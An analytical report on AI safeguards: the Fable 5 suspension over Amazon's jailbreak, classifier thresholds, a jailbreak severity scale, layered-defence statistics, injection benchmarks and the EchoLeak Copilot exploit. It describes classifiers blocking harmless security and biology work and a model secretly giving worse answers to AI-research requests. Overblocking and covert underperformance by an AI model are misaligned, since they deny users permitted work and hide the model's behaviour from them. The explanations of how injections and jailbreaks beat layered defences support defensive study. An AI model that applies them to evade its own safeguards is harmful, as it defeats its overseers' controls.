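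Amazon's finding had much larger consequences. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, found a bypass while testing Fable and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else, and they urged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models. *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (Axios, 2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning.

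On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., by Anthropic's account, they gave it 90 minutes. Shortly after 5 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get government approval before offering either model to any foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

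The government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

### What the bypass showed

An Amazon spokesperson told reporters that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it does not share the details. People familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios that the main worry was Fable writing proofs of concept, which are short programs that demonstrate a flaw (*Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*, 2026). Security teams use them to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can use them as a starting point.

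Anthropic's account became less reassuring over time. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the suspension, said that the bypass had turned up a few minor, known flaws. On 30 June, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw. But Anthropic had found that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

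Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security company Luta Security. She argues in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that the researchers had made ordinary defensive requests, and that Anthropic could not block these without making the model worse at repairing software. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They wrote that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". Moussouris noted that the colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's report, so their letter is evidence about what other models can do, not about this bypass.

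Officials were less concerned with the particular flaws. They reasoned that if American researchers could jailbreak the model, foreign adversaries could too, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. One official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because none had reached the level of Mythos. Another person familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness", and said the controls would never have happened if the company had fixed the bypass or paused access. David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, called the issue serious but easy to resolve.

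Anthropic answered a narrower question than the government had asked. Its comparison with weaker models is good evidence that Amazon's researchers obtained nothing new, but much weaker evidence about what an attacker could have obtained by the same route. A task that even Haiku 4.5 can do doesn't show whether that route also gave access to Fable's more dangerous skills. Anthropic says it did not. It also says that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic's account is accurate, the department's own specialists thought highly of the safeguards that its Secretary had judged inadequate.

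According to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which no company can provide. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev of NIST that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that works, and that time matters more to a company deciding whether to release a model.

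The suspension is also a poor guide to what the government would accept from another company, because relations with Anthropic were already bad. The administration had fallen out with the company over military uses of Claude and which foreign firms had received Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

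### The safety margin as a threshold

Anthropic had expected Fable's classifiers to block many harmless requests. It calls these requests the "safety margin" and made the margin much larger for Fable than for any earlier model, which amounts to choosing a low threshold.

A simple calculation shows why a company might do this. Suppose a classifier estimates that a request has probability *p* of being harmful. Let *F* be the cost of blocking a harmless request and *M* the cost of missing a harmful one. Blocking is the better choice when the expected cost of a miss exceeds the expected cost of a false alarm:

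*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the company should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If a new model makes each miss ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 0.1%, even though the classifier has not changed. The fallback reduces *F*, and so lowers the threshold further, because a user loses less by getting an answer from Opus 4.8 than by getting a refusal. These ratios are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. Someone who thinks Fable adds little to what attackers can already do will want a much higher threshold than someone who fears a crippled power grid.

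After Fable returned, Anthropic published a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should block.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Break-in tests, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
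| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can also find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

The boundary between the two middle categories depends on what other companies' models can do. A request to look for flaws in a program seldom indicates how hard those flaws are to find, so the classifier can only estimate the difficulty.

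Anthropic argues that a wide margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that were probably harmless anyway. The company calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from a narrow harmful one, which unblocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and from a universal one. It classified everything reported against Fable so far as minor. Amazon's finding is hard to classify that way, because Anthropic itself lists writing exploits as high-risk and Fable had written one, even if weaker models could have done the same.

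### What the margin cost users

At launch, Anthropic estimated that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. A low average can hide frequent interruptions for a small group of users. If security work made up 2% of all sessions, interrupting every one of those sessions would add only two percentage points to the total. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the magazine CSO that his routine incident response, detection and basic forensic tasks had fallen back from Fable to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's later list includes incident response among the benign uses. This was one person's early testing, but the open letter made the same complaint, saying that Fable's protections had become a joke among security workers on launch day.

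The agreement that brought Fable back made this worse for a time. During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic found that the classifier blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more in its announcement. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* describes the fix as a single filter tuned to one technique. The 99% figure therefore measures performance against a known attack, and earlier tests of detectors show that such results are a poor guide to performance against an attacker who adapts.

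In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, Moussouris wrote that this was the outcome she had warned about. She argued that debugging is the daily work of defenders, most of whom will never qualify for Mythos, while attackers can use open-weight and foreign models. Her argument is strongest for flaws that those models can also find. For flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find, blocking Fable does hinder attackers, at least until other models catch up.

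Anthropic then relaxed the classifiers in stages. It had launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked rather than delay the whole model by weeks or months. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users' sessions had stopped in the middle of harmless tasks. In August, after consulting experts, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that this cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Fable could now help people interpret lab results or understand symptoms, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Opus 5.

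Axios's *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported on 1 September that some users could expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Joseph Perla, who runs a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude partly because of the interventions.

Both reductions count all interventions, including correct ones, so they don't show how much false positives fell. A company can cut interventions by building a better classifier or by raising the threshold on the old one, which lets more attacks through. Anthropic says its biology classifier is now better at subtle distinctions and still generally triggers on dangerous content. But it doesn't say how many harmful requests the classifier missed before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell how much of the 85% reduction came from a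 better classifier and how much from a higher threshold.

### Visible and hidden safeguards

Fable also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. If someone asked for help developing frontier language models, Fable still answered, but Anthropic deliberately made the answer less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that the company disclosed this in Fable's system card, a long technical document, and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Critics objected that a tool should either do what the user asks or say that it won't.

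Anthropic reversed the decision within two days. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quotes its apology: "We made the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests of this kind would now fall back openly to Opus 4.8, as other flagged requests did. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

Secrecy does have a security benefit, because with a visible fallback an attacker can see after every attempt whether the classifier caught it. Such feedback helped attackers in the tests of adaptive attacks. WinBuzzer (2026) notes that visible safeguards may be easier to probe and may produce more false positives while the classifiers improve. Moussouris similarly notes that refusals can reveal what a company considers dangerous.

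The drawbacks of hiding a safeguard are probably greater, at least for a product that researchers depend on. A scientist whose experiment fails can't tell whether the idea was bad or the safeguard limited the model's answers, and a hidden safeguard can distort tests of the model. Users' complaints about Fable's visible fallbacks helped Anthropic learn where its classifiers were wrong, but users can't report false alarms they don't notice. Doubt about hidden safeguards also extends well beyond the 0.03%, because anyone who gets a disappointing answer can wonder whether a safeguard was responsible.

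### A severity scale for jailbreaks

During the June dispute, Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers score a jailbreak on four axes:

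- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can learn the technique.

The sum of the scores gives a provisional level. Reviewers may raise this level, for example if the developer cannot fix the problem quickly, but may not lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, however easy it is to find or use.

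Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a very serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model at that time and got it to find the flaw before any other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a high score for capability gain, because it would have given attackers something they could not get elsewhere. The same jailbreak today would be rated CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell.

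By Anthropic's account of Amazon's report, the bypass would score at or near zero on capability gain. The scale therefore adopts Anthropic's position in the June argument, that a jailbreak is only as bad as what it adds to existing tools. This is a sensible way to decide which reported jailbreaks to fix first, but it is awkward as a standard for releasing models. Whenever a company releases a more capable model with weaker safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' models score as less severe, even though the total danger has increased.

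Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, also criticises the scale for borrowing from CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 rating for software flaws. CVSS measures severity without considering whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected machine does. The newsletter cites research showing that choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone is no better than picking them at random, and notes that the US government has stopped basing its agencies' repair deadlines on CVSS. Anthropic's scale similarly ignores where the model is running, although the same jailbreak is much more serious in an agent that controls a company's servers than in a customer-service chatbot.

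The newsletter also doubts that people will trust a scale owned by the companies being rated, and would prefer one owned by a body such as OWASP, a non-profit that already has a draft scoring system for AI flaws. Its writer helped found that project, so the preference is not neutral, but companies do have a conflict of interest when they own the scale used to rate them.

Before the controls ended, CNAS proposed a government process instead. CAISI and the National Security Agency would receive reports, reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other companies' models and recommend a response. They would also assess each one on four axes, including depth, which is missing from Anthropic's scale. Depth is whether a jailbreak works for one reply, a whole conversation or a long agent task. This would have been useful for judging the British result in June, which went from one reply to a long agent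 task within days. CNAS agrees with Anthropic that a jailbreak is less serious if it unlocks only what attackers can already get.

### Evidence that would settle the question

The dispute over Amazon's bypass was partly about facts that an independent laboratory could establish. It would need a set of hacking tasks that Mythos 5 can do and public models mostly can't. Let *U* be the success rate of Mythos 5 without its safeguards, *B* that of the best model an attacker could use anyway, and *J* that of Fable 5 with the jailbreak. The share of the dangerous extra ability that the jailbreak releases is

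(*J* − *B*) / (*U* − *B*).

If *U* is 80%, *B* is 30% and *J* is 35%, the jailbreak closes 10% of the gap between *B* and *U*. A result near zero on hard tasks would support Anthropic's claim far better than showing that weak models can do easy tasks. A result near 100% would have justified the government's alarm, even if the first flaws Amazon found were trivial.

Testers would also have to measure how much effort a universal jailbreak takes. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference, for some kinds of request, in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. The institute has nevertheless found weaknesses in every system it has tested. Expert hours are a better measure than a yes-or-no result, but testers would also need to measure how long a working jailbreak lasts before Anthropic notices it, because the company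 aims to detect jailbreaks before anyone uses them at scale. A jailbreak that takes 100 hours to find is a much smaller threat if it lasts an afternoon than if it lasts for months.

Tests with automated attacks already provide some of this evidence. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 on 7,826 harmful requests with four families of attack. An earlier version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), found that Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 resisted most attacks, including nearly all those that used fixed disguises. Most successful attacks came from programs that kept revising their attempts. The requests covered ten kinds of harm, so the study does not isolate the cybersecurity classifiers that worried the government.

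Anthropic could publish, for each threshold change, the share of harmful requests missed and the share of harmless ones blocked, with separate figures for groups such as security staff and biologists. Readers could then see whether a drop in blocking came from a more accurate classifier or a looser threshold, and which groups were having harmless requests blocked to maintain the safety margin.

Even with complete figures, companies and governments would have to decide how much blocked work to accept for a given reduction in risk. They can at least decide before a launch, by agreeing which level of jailbreak calls for a patch and which for a suspension. Anthropic has promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to begin countermeasures immediately after confirming a jailbreak of the most severe class. It has not said which level, if any,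 would lead it to withdraw a model.

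## How much protection layers add when they are combined

Anthropic protected Fable 5 with classifiers, trained the model to refuse, stored traffic and banned accounts. Nearly everyone who works on these defences recommends some mix of this kind, but they disagree about how much each extra layer adds. Multiplying the layers' miss rates together can give a very low combined rate, but that figure is correct only if the layers fail independently.

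### Multiplying miss rates

Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If they fail on the same attacks, 10% still get through and the second detector adds nothing. In general,

share that both miss = *m* × *c*,

where *m* is the first detector's miss rate and *c* is the share of those missed attacks that the second detector also misses. Developers usually publish a miss rate for all attacks, which can be far lower than *c*.

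Some attacks are harder than others for every detector, and this alone creates a large overlap. Suppose 90% of attacks use familiar wording, and each detector misses 2% of them. The other 10% use unfamiliar wording, and each detector misses 82% of those. Each detector still misses 10% overall. Even if chance decides which attacks of each kind get through, both detectors miss

0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%.

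A second detector can also add false alarms. If each detector flags 1% of harmless messages and either can block a message, the system blocks between 1% and 2% of them. A second detector that misses most of the same attacks as the first can nearly double the number of harmless messages blocked while stopping few extra attacks.

An attacker can get past any layer that fails at random by trying repeatedly. An attack that works 1% of the time succeeds at least once in 100 independent tries with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. If another layer cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the probability falls to about 10%, and the attacker needs 1,000 tries to get back to 63%. The added layer helps a lot if the provider bans accounts after a few failures, but much less if each try is a free email. The attacker can also spread the tries over many victims. At a 1% success rate, an injection sent to 1,000 inboxes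 would hijack about ten agents.

### Layers that fail together and layers that don't

Similar detectors tend to miss the same attacks because they process the same text and learn from overlapping sets of known attacks. Prompt Guard 2 and Protect AI's detector also use the same family of encoder. An injection worded like a routine office rule gives neither detector much evidence of an attack.

In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject competition, teams tried to hijack an email assistant. Multiplying the shares of teams that beat each of the four defences at the hardest level gives 4.4%, a rough estimate of the share that would beat all four at once if the defences failed independently. The actual share was 16.6%. Part of the gap comes from skill, since a team that can beat one defence is more likely to beat another. Real attackers also differ in skill, so a company should expect a similar gap.

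Combining a detector with the assistant's own resistance worked much better. In the main phase, about 52% of emails got past the detectors and 6.6% made the assistant send the required message, as calculated from the published figures. If the two outcomes had been unrelated, about 3.4% of emails would have done both, but only 0.8% did, probably because the commands that worked best were also the easiest to detect. Some of the unflagged emails were probably weak attempts, which would exaggerate the effect.

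Tool limits and detectors fail for different reasons. If code allows email only to the user's contacts, no rewording of an attack will get an email sent to a stranger. An attacker can still get a false figure into a permitted email, but that is worth much less to them than a copy of the mailbox. Miss rates don't measure this reduction in damage, which is a large part of what tool limits and information-flow designs such as CaMeL provide.

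Anthropic combines two classifiers that act at different points. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes probes that inspect tool results before the model acts on them. In auto mode, now the default permission setting of the coding agent Claude Code, another classifier blocks tool calls that look dangerous. Anthropic argues that an attack would have to defeat both independently, but their failures may be correlated, because an injection that asks for an ordinary action in ordinary words could look harmless at both points.

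### Injection rates in recent system cards

Anthropic publishes some of the most detailed measurements of a model with and without an extra protection layer. It tested coding agents with Shade, an automated attacker made by Gray Swan that revises its injections. Shade had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. The table gives the September 2026 results for models that reason before acting.

| Model | Successful attempts, without and with probes | Scenarios broken, without and with probes |
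|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% and 2.05% | 31 and 18 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% and 2.42% | 31 and 20 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% and 0.39% | 27 and 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% and 0.09% | 7 and 5 of 40 |

On Fable 5.1, the probes cut successful attempts by 78% but broken scenarios by only 42%. Which figure is more relevant depends on how many tries a real attacker gets. The successes were also concentrated in certain scenarios. If each attempt against Fable 5.1 with probes had an independent 2.05% chance of success, 200 tries per scenario would have broken about 98% of the scenarios, but Shade broke 45%.

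The choice of model mattered more than the probes. Shade broke fewer scenarios on Sonnet 5 without probes than on the more capable Fable 5.1 with them. But differences of a few scenarios mean little. When Sonnet 5's reasoning was turned off, Shade broke seven scenarios with probes and four without.

Gray Swan had trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the models in this test, so an attacker who practised on Fable 5.1 and its probes might do better. But Gray Swan had also trained Shade on the exact scenarios in the test. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the target deployment, and they risk being detected with every attempt.

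Fixed attacks give a much rosier picture. Gray Swan's benchmark contains 1,804 injections collected in its public competitions. Without injection probes, an attacker's chance of hijacking Fable 5.1 was 0.1% after one try, 0.7% after 10 and 1.0% after 15. The figure after 15 tries varied by setting:

| Setting | Chance of success against Fable 5.1 after 15 tries |
|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | 4.1% |
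| Coding | 0.3% |
| Calling other tools | 0.0% |

The coding figure here is 0.3%, but Shade broke 31 of 40 coding scenarios on the same model, also without probes. The two results don't isolate the effect of adaptation, because the scenarios differed and Shade had far more tries. Still, a buyer who saw only the first result would badly underestimate the risk.

After 15 tries, the attack success rate was between 24% and 53% for most models from other companies, and 9.2% for the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash. Anthropic left out models that had been targets in the competitions, because many of the attacks exploit weaknesses specific to those models.

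Even a single benchmark changes over time. The Decoder reported a rate of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 tries when the model came out. In September the rate was 4.8%, on a version of the benchmark with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks.

The Decoder reported no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser-agent scenarios. The safeguards probably contributed to results like this. In its September browser test, Anthropic reused attacks developed against Opus 4.7 and found that they still worked on newer models that had no additional safeguards.

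Earlier figures for computer use show that an attacker is more likely to get past a layered defence after repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, one attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In the coding test from that time, none of the 200 attempts worked. Opus 5's result in September was worse, but the attacker and the scenarios may have changed, so it doesn't show that newer models are easier to hijack.

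*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's published figures for GPT-6 Sol, which resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. GPT-6 Sol's failure rate was about 290 times as high for indirect injections, to which agents are most exposed. If each indirect attempt had an independent 2.87% chance of success, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 24 tries.

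### One layer can hide another's failure

A test of the whole system may not reveal that one layer has stopped working. The biosecurity group SecureBio tested several configurations of GPT-6.2 Astra in October 2026, before its release. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version with OpenAI's external classifiers switched off rarely refused requests in a test about evading biological screening. With the production safeguards on, every version refused every request. An outsider who tested only the finished service would not have seen that almost all the protection on this task came from the classifiers.

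OpenAI then supplied a version whose own training made it refuse every request in the test. The classifiers had covered for the earlier version's weakness, as a second layer should, and SecureBio could see that weakness only because OpenAI let it switch them off. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that it also adjusted both models' refusal boundaries after noticing that their resistance to jailbreaks had slipped. A layer that worked in one model can weaken in the next, so companies need to test each layer separately at every release.

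### Training the model to resist

The model's own resistance to injections is also a layer, and it adds little overhead because it needs no separate check. Developers usually build it by having an automated attacker search for injections that work, then training the agent to ignore them and finish the user's task. They often assume that a better attacker will produce a better defence.

A November 2026 experiment contradicts this. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two published attack programs, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B, a small open model. It trained one copy of the model on each program's successful attacks, then tried three kinds of attack that were new to both copies. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) gives the counts behind the result.

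| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate while collecting attacks | 68.75% | 33.39% |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Tasks hijacked after training, under the strongest new attack | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection produced the weaker agent. He and colleagues blame mode collapse, in which an attack program finds one trick that works and keeps repeating it. Both programs learn by writing a group of injections, trying them all and giving each a reward *r* of 1 if it works and 0 if it fails. They then compute

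*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the group's average reward and standard deviation. Training makes injections with a positive *A* more likely. If two out of eight work, *μ* is 0.25 and *σ* about 0.43, so the two successes score +1.73 and the failures −0.58. A third success using a completely new trick would score no higher than one that repeated an old trick.

Both programs include a safeguard against repetition, but it measures only differences in wording. Zorz notes that RL-Hammer could satisfy its check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. An agent trained on thousands of such rewordings learns to resist a few tricks very well but remains vulnerable to others.

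The program with the higher success rate produced the weaker agent in three of the experiment's four setups, so a developer's count of successful training attacks is poor evidence of how robust its agent is. However, the difference is only eight tasks, and the researchers had chosen the 40 test tasks because simple attacks already worked on them. The experiment also compared two programs, so it doesn't show that adding more attacks from the same program makes an agent weaker. The result does suggest that two layers could acquire the same blind spots if a company trained both its agent and its detector on one repetitive collection of attacks.

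PIPETTE breaks successful attacks down into a small set of reusable strategies and gives the attack program an extra reward for a successful attack that the known strategies can't explain. It then trains the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. This training assigns credit to individual tokens because a single score for the whole run doesn't show which step went wrong, and may teach agents to give up whenever a document looks suspicious.

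Standard attacks succeeded against the trained agents less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries hijacked 0% to 10% of the 40 difficult tasks, depending on the model. Without attacks, the trained Qwen3-4B also completed slightly more tasks, 64.95% against 61.86%. The developers reported these results themselves, and even where the training worked well, some attacks still succeeded and another layer would have to stop them.

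### How one email got through Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can read a company's email and files. In 2025 the firm Aim Security found a flaw in it called EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws. Cross notes that an attacker could extract data by sending an employee an email, without the employee doing anything.

According to Aim Security, three layers failed. Microsoft's injection classifier let the email through because the text appeared to address a human reader. A filter meant to remove outside links from Copilot's answers missed some forms of link. The page could load images only from approved addresses, but some of those belonged to Microsoft services that would forward a request to another site.

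Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It said it knew of no customers who had been harmed, and gave few details of the change.

Multiplying the layers' miss rates would not have predicted this risk, because once researchers had found a gap in each layer, they could exploit them all with one email. Two of the failed layers were ordinary code, so deterministic rules aren't automatically safe either. But programmers can permanently close a gap in a link filter, whereas a classifier that has learned to catch one email may miss a reworded version. If the service had never loaded outside images, the filter would not have needed to recognise every link.

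### What Lockdown Mode turns off

OpenAI took that simpler approach with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting introduced in February 2026. *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as protection for a small group, such as executives and security teams at prominent organisations, and says most users don't need it. Administrators of the Enterprise, Edu, Healthcare and Teachers plans could turn it on for chosen staff. In June, OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts and to businesses that manage their own subscriptions.

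The setting turns off or restricts these features:

- Live web browsing. ChatGPT can read only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored, so it sends no request to an outside site.
- Images in responses.
- Deep Research, including shopping research, and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks by itself.
- Network access for code that ChatGPT writes in its Canvas editor.
- Live connections to other services.
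- File downloads.

Each of these could carry private data out of a conversation. Willison (2026) welcomed Lockdown Mode. He calls it a "lethal trifecta" when a model has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send data out. Lockdown Mode restricts the model's ability to send data out, and it works even if the model follows every injected instruction.

It doesn't stop injections from reaching the model. In the help page that Willison quotes, OpenAI warns that an injection could arrive in a stored web page or an uploaded file and still make an answer inaccurate. There may also still be ways for data to get out, because administrators can allow particular apps, and particular actions within them, that their staff need for work. If they allow an action that sends messages, an injection might use it, so the guarantee depends on which exceptions they make.

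### What each layer costs

The table sets out the main costs, using results from earlier sections where they exist.

| Layer | Delay and compute | Blocked work | Upkeep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small injection detector | Under a tenth of a second per passage | Almost none to most tool results, depending on the detector and agent | Retraining on new attacks and choosing a new threshold each time |
| Language model as guard | Up to several seconds per check | Varies widely with the model | Editing the policy and retesting |
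| Probe followed by a classifier | About 1% of the main model's compute at Anthropic | 0.05% of real traffic at Anthropic | Retraining the probe for each new model |
| Trained resistance | None when serving, but a training run beforehand | Some agents abandon legitimate tasks | Repeating the training and tests for each new model |
| CaMeL | More than three times the tokens in tests on small models | 7 percentage points of tasks with o3, about 35 with small models | Writing policies for new tools |
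| Features switched off | None | Everything that needs those features | Reviewing the exceptions |

Delays and false alarms add up when an agent runs these checks many times per task. If an agent reads 20 tool results, a detector that takes 0.09 seconds for each adds about two seconds, while a guard that takes three seconds for each adds a minute unless the checks run in parallel with other work. If the detector flags 0.6% of harmless results and its errors are independent, it will interrupt about 11% of tasks. A second, equally accurate detector could raise that to 21%.

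A public chat service without tools mostly faces jailbreaks, and limits on tools add little against them. Trained refusals and an exchange classifier for a few dangerous subjects suit it better, with a probe run first to save compute. OpenAI also uses offline detection as one of its layers against cyber abuse. Offline detection can run for longer and compare many conversations, but it acts too late to stop the first harmful answer.

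An email agent has all three parts of the "lethal trifecta" (access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out), so its developer should first restrict who can receive mail and stop the page from loading external images. Asking the user to confirm before the agent emails a new address guards against most of the remaining leaks without interrupting every message. A detector is still useful for finding hidden text that would distort a summary, but the developer should set its threshold using real emails, and it may be better to attach a warning to a flagged message than to withhold it.

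Coding agents are harder to restrict because they need to run commands, install packages and edit many files. A sandbox with narrow credentials limits what a hijacked agent can reach, and a person can review its changes before they enter the product. Probes help, but Shade broke 18 of 40 scenarios on Fable 5.1 with probes running, so they shouldn't be the only protection for a company's passwords against a malicious code comment. Network access needs the tightest limit. OpenAI labels it "Elevated Risk" in its coding agent, Codex, and lets developers list the sites the agent may contact and the kinds of request it may send. The list of sites should be short and exclude any that forward requests elsewhere, because data could leave Copilot through an approved address that did this.
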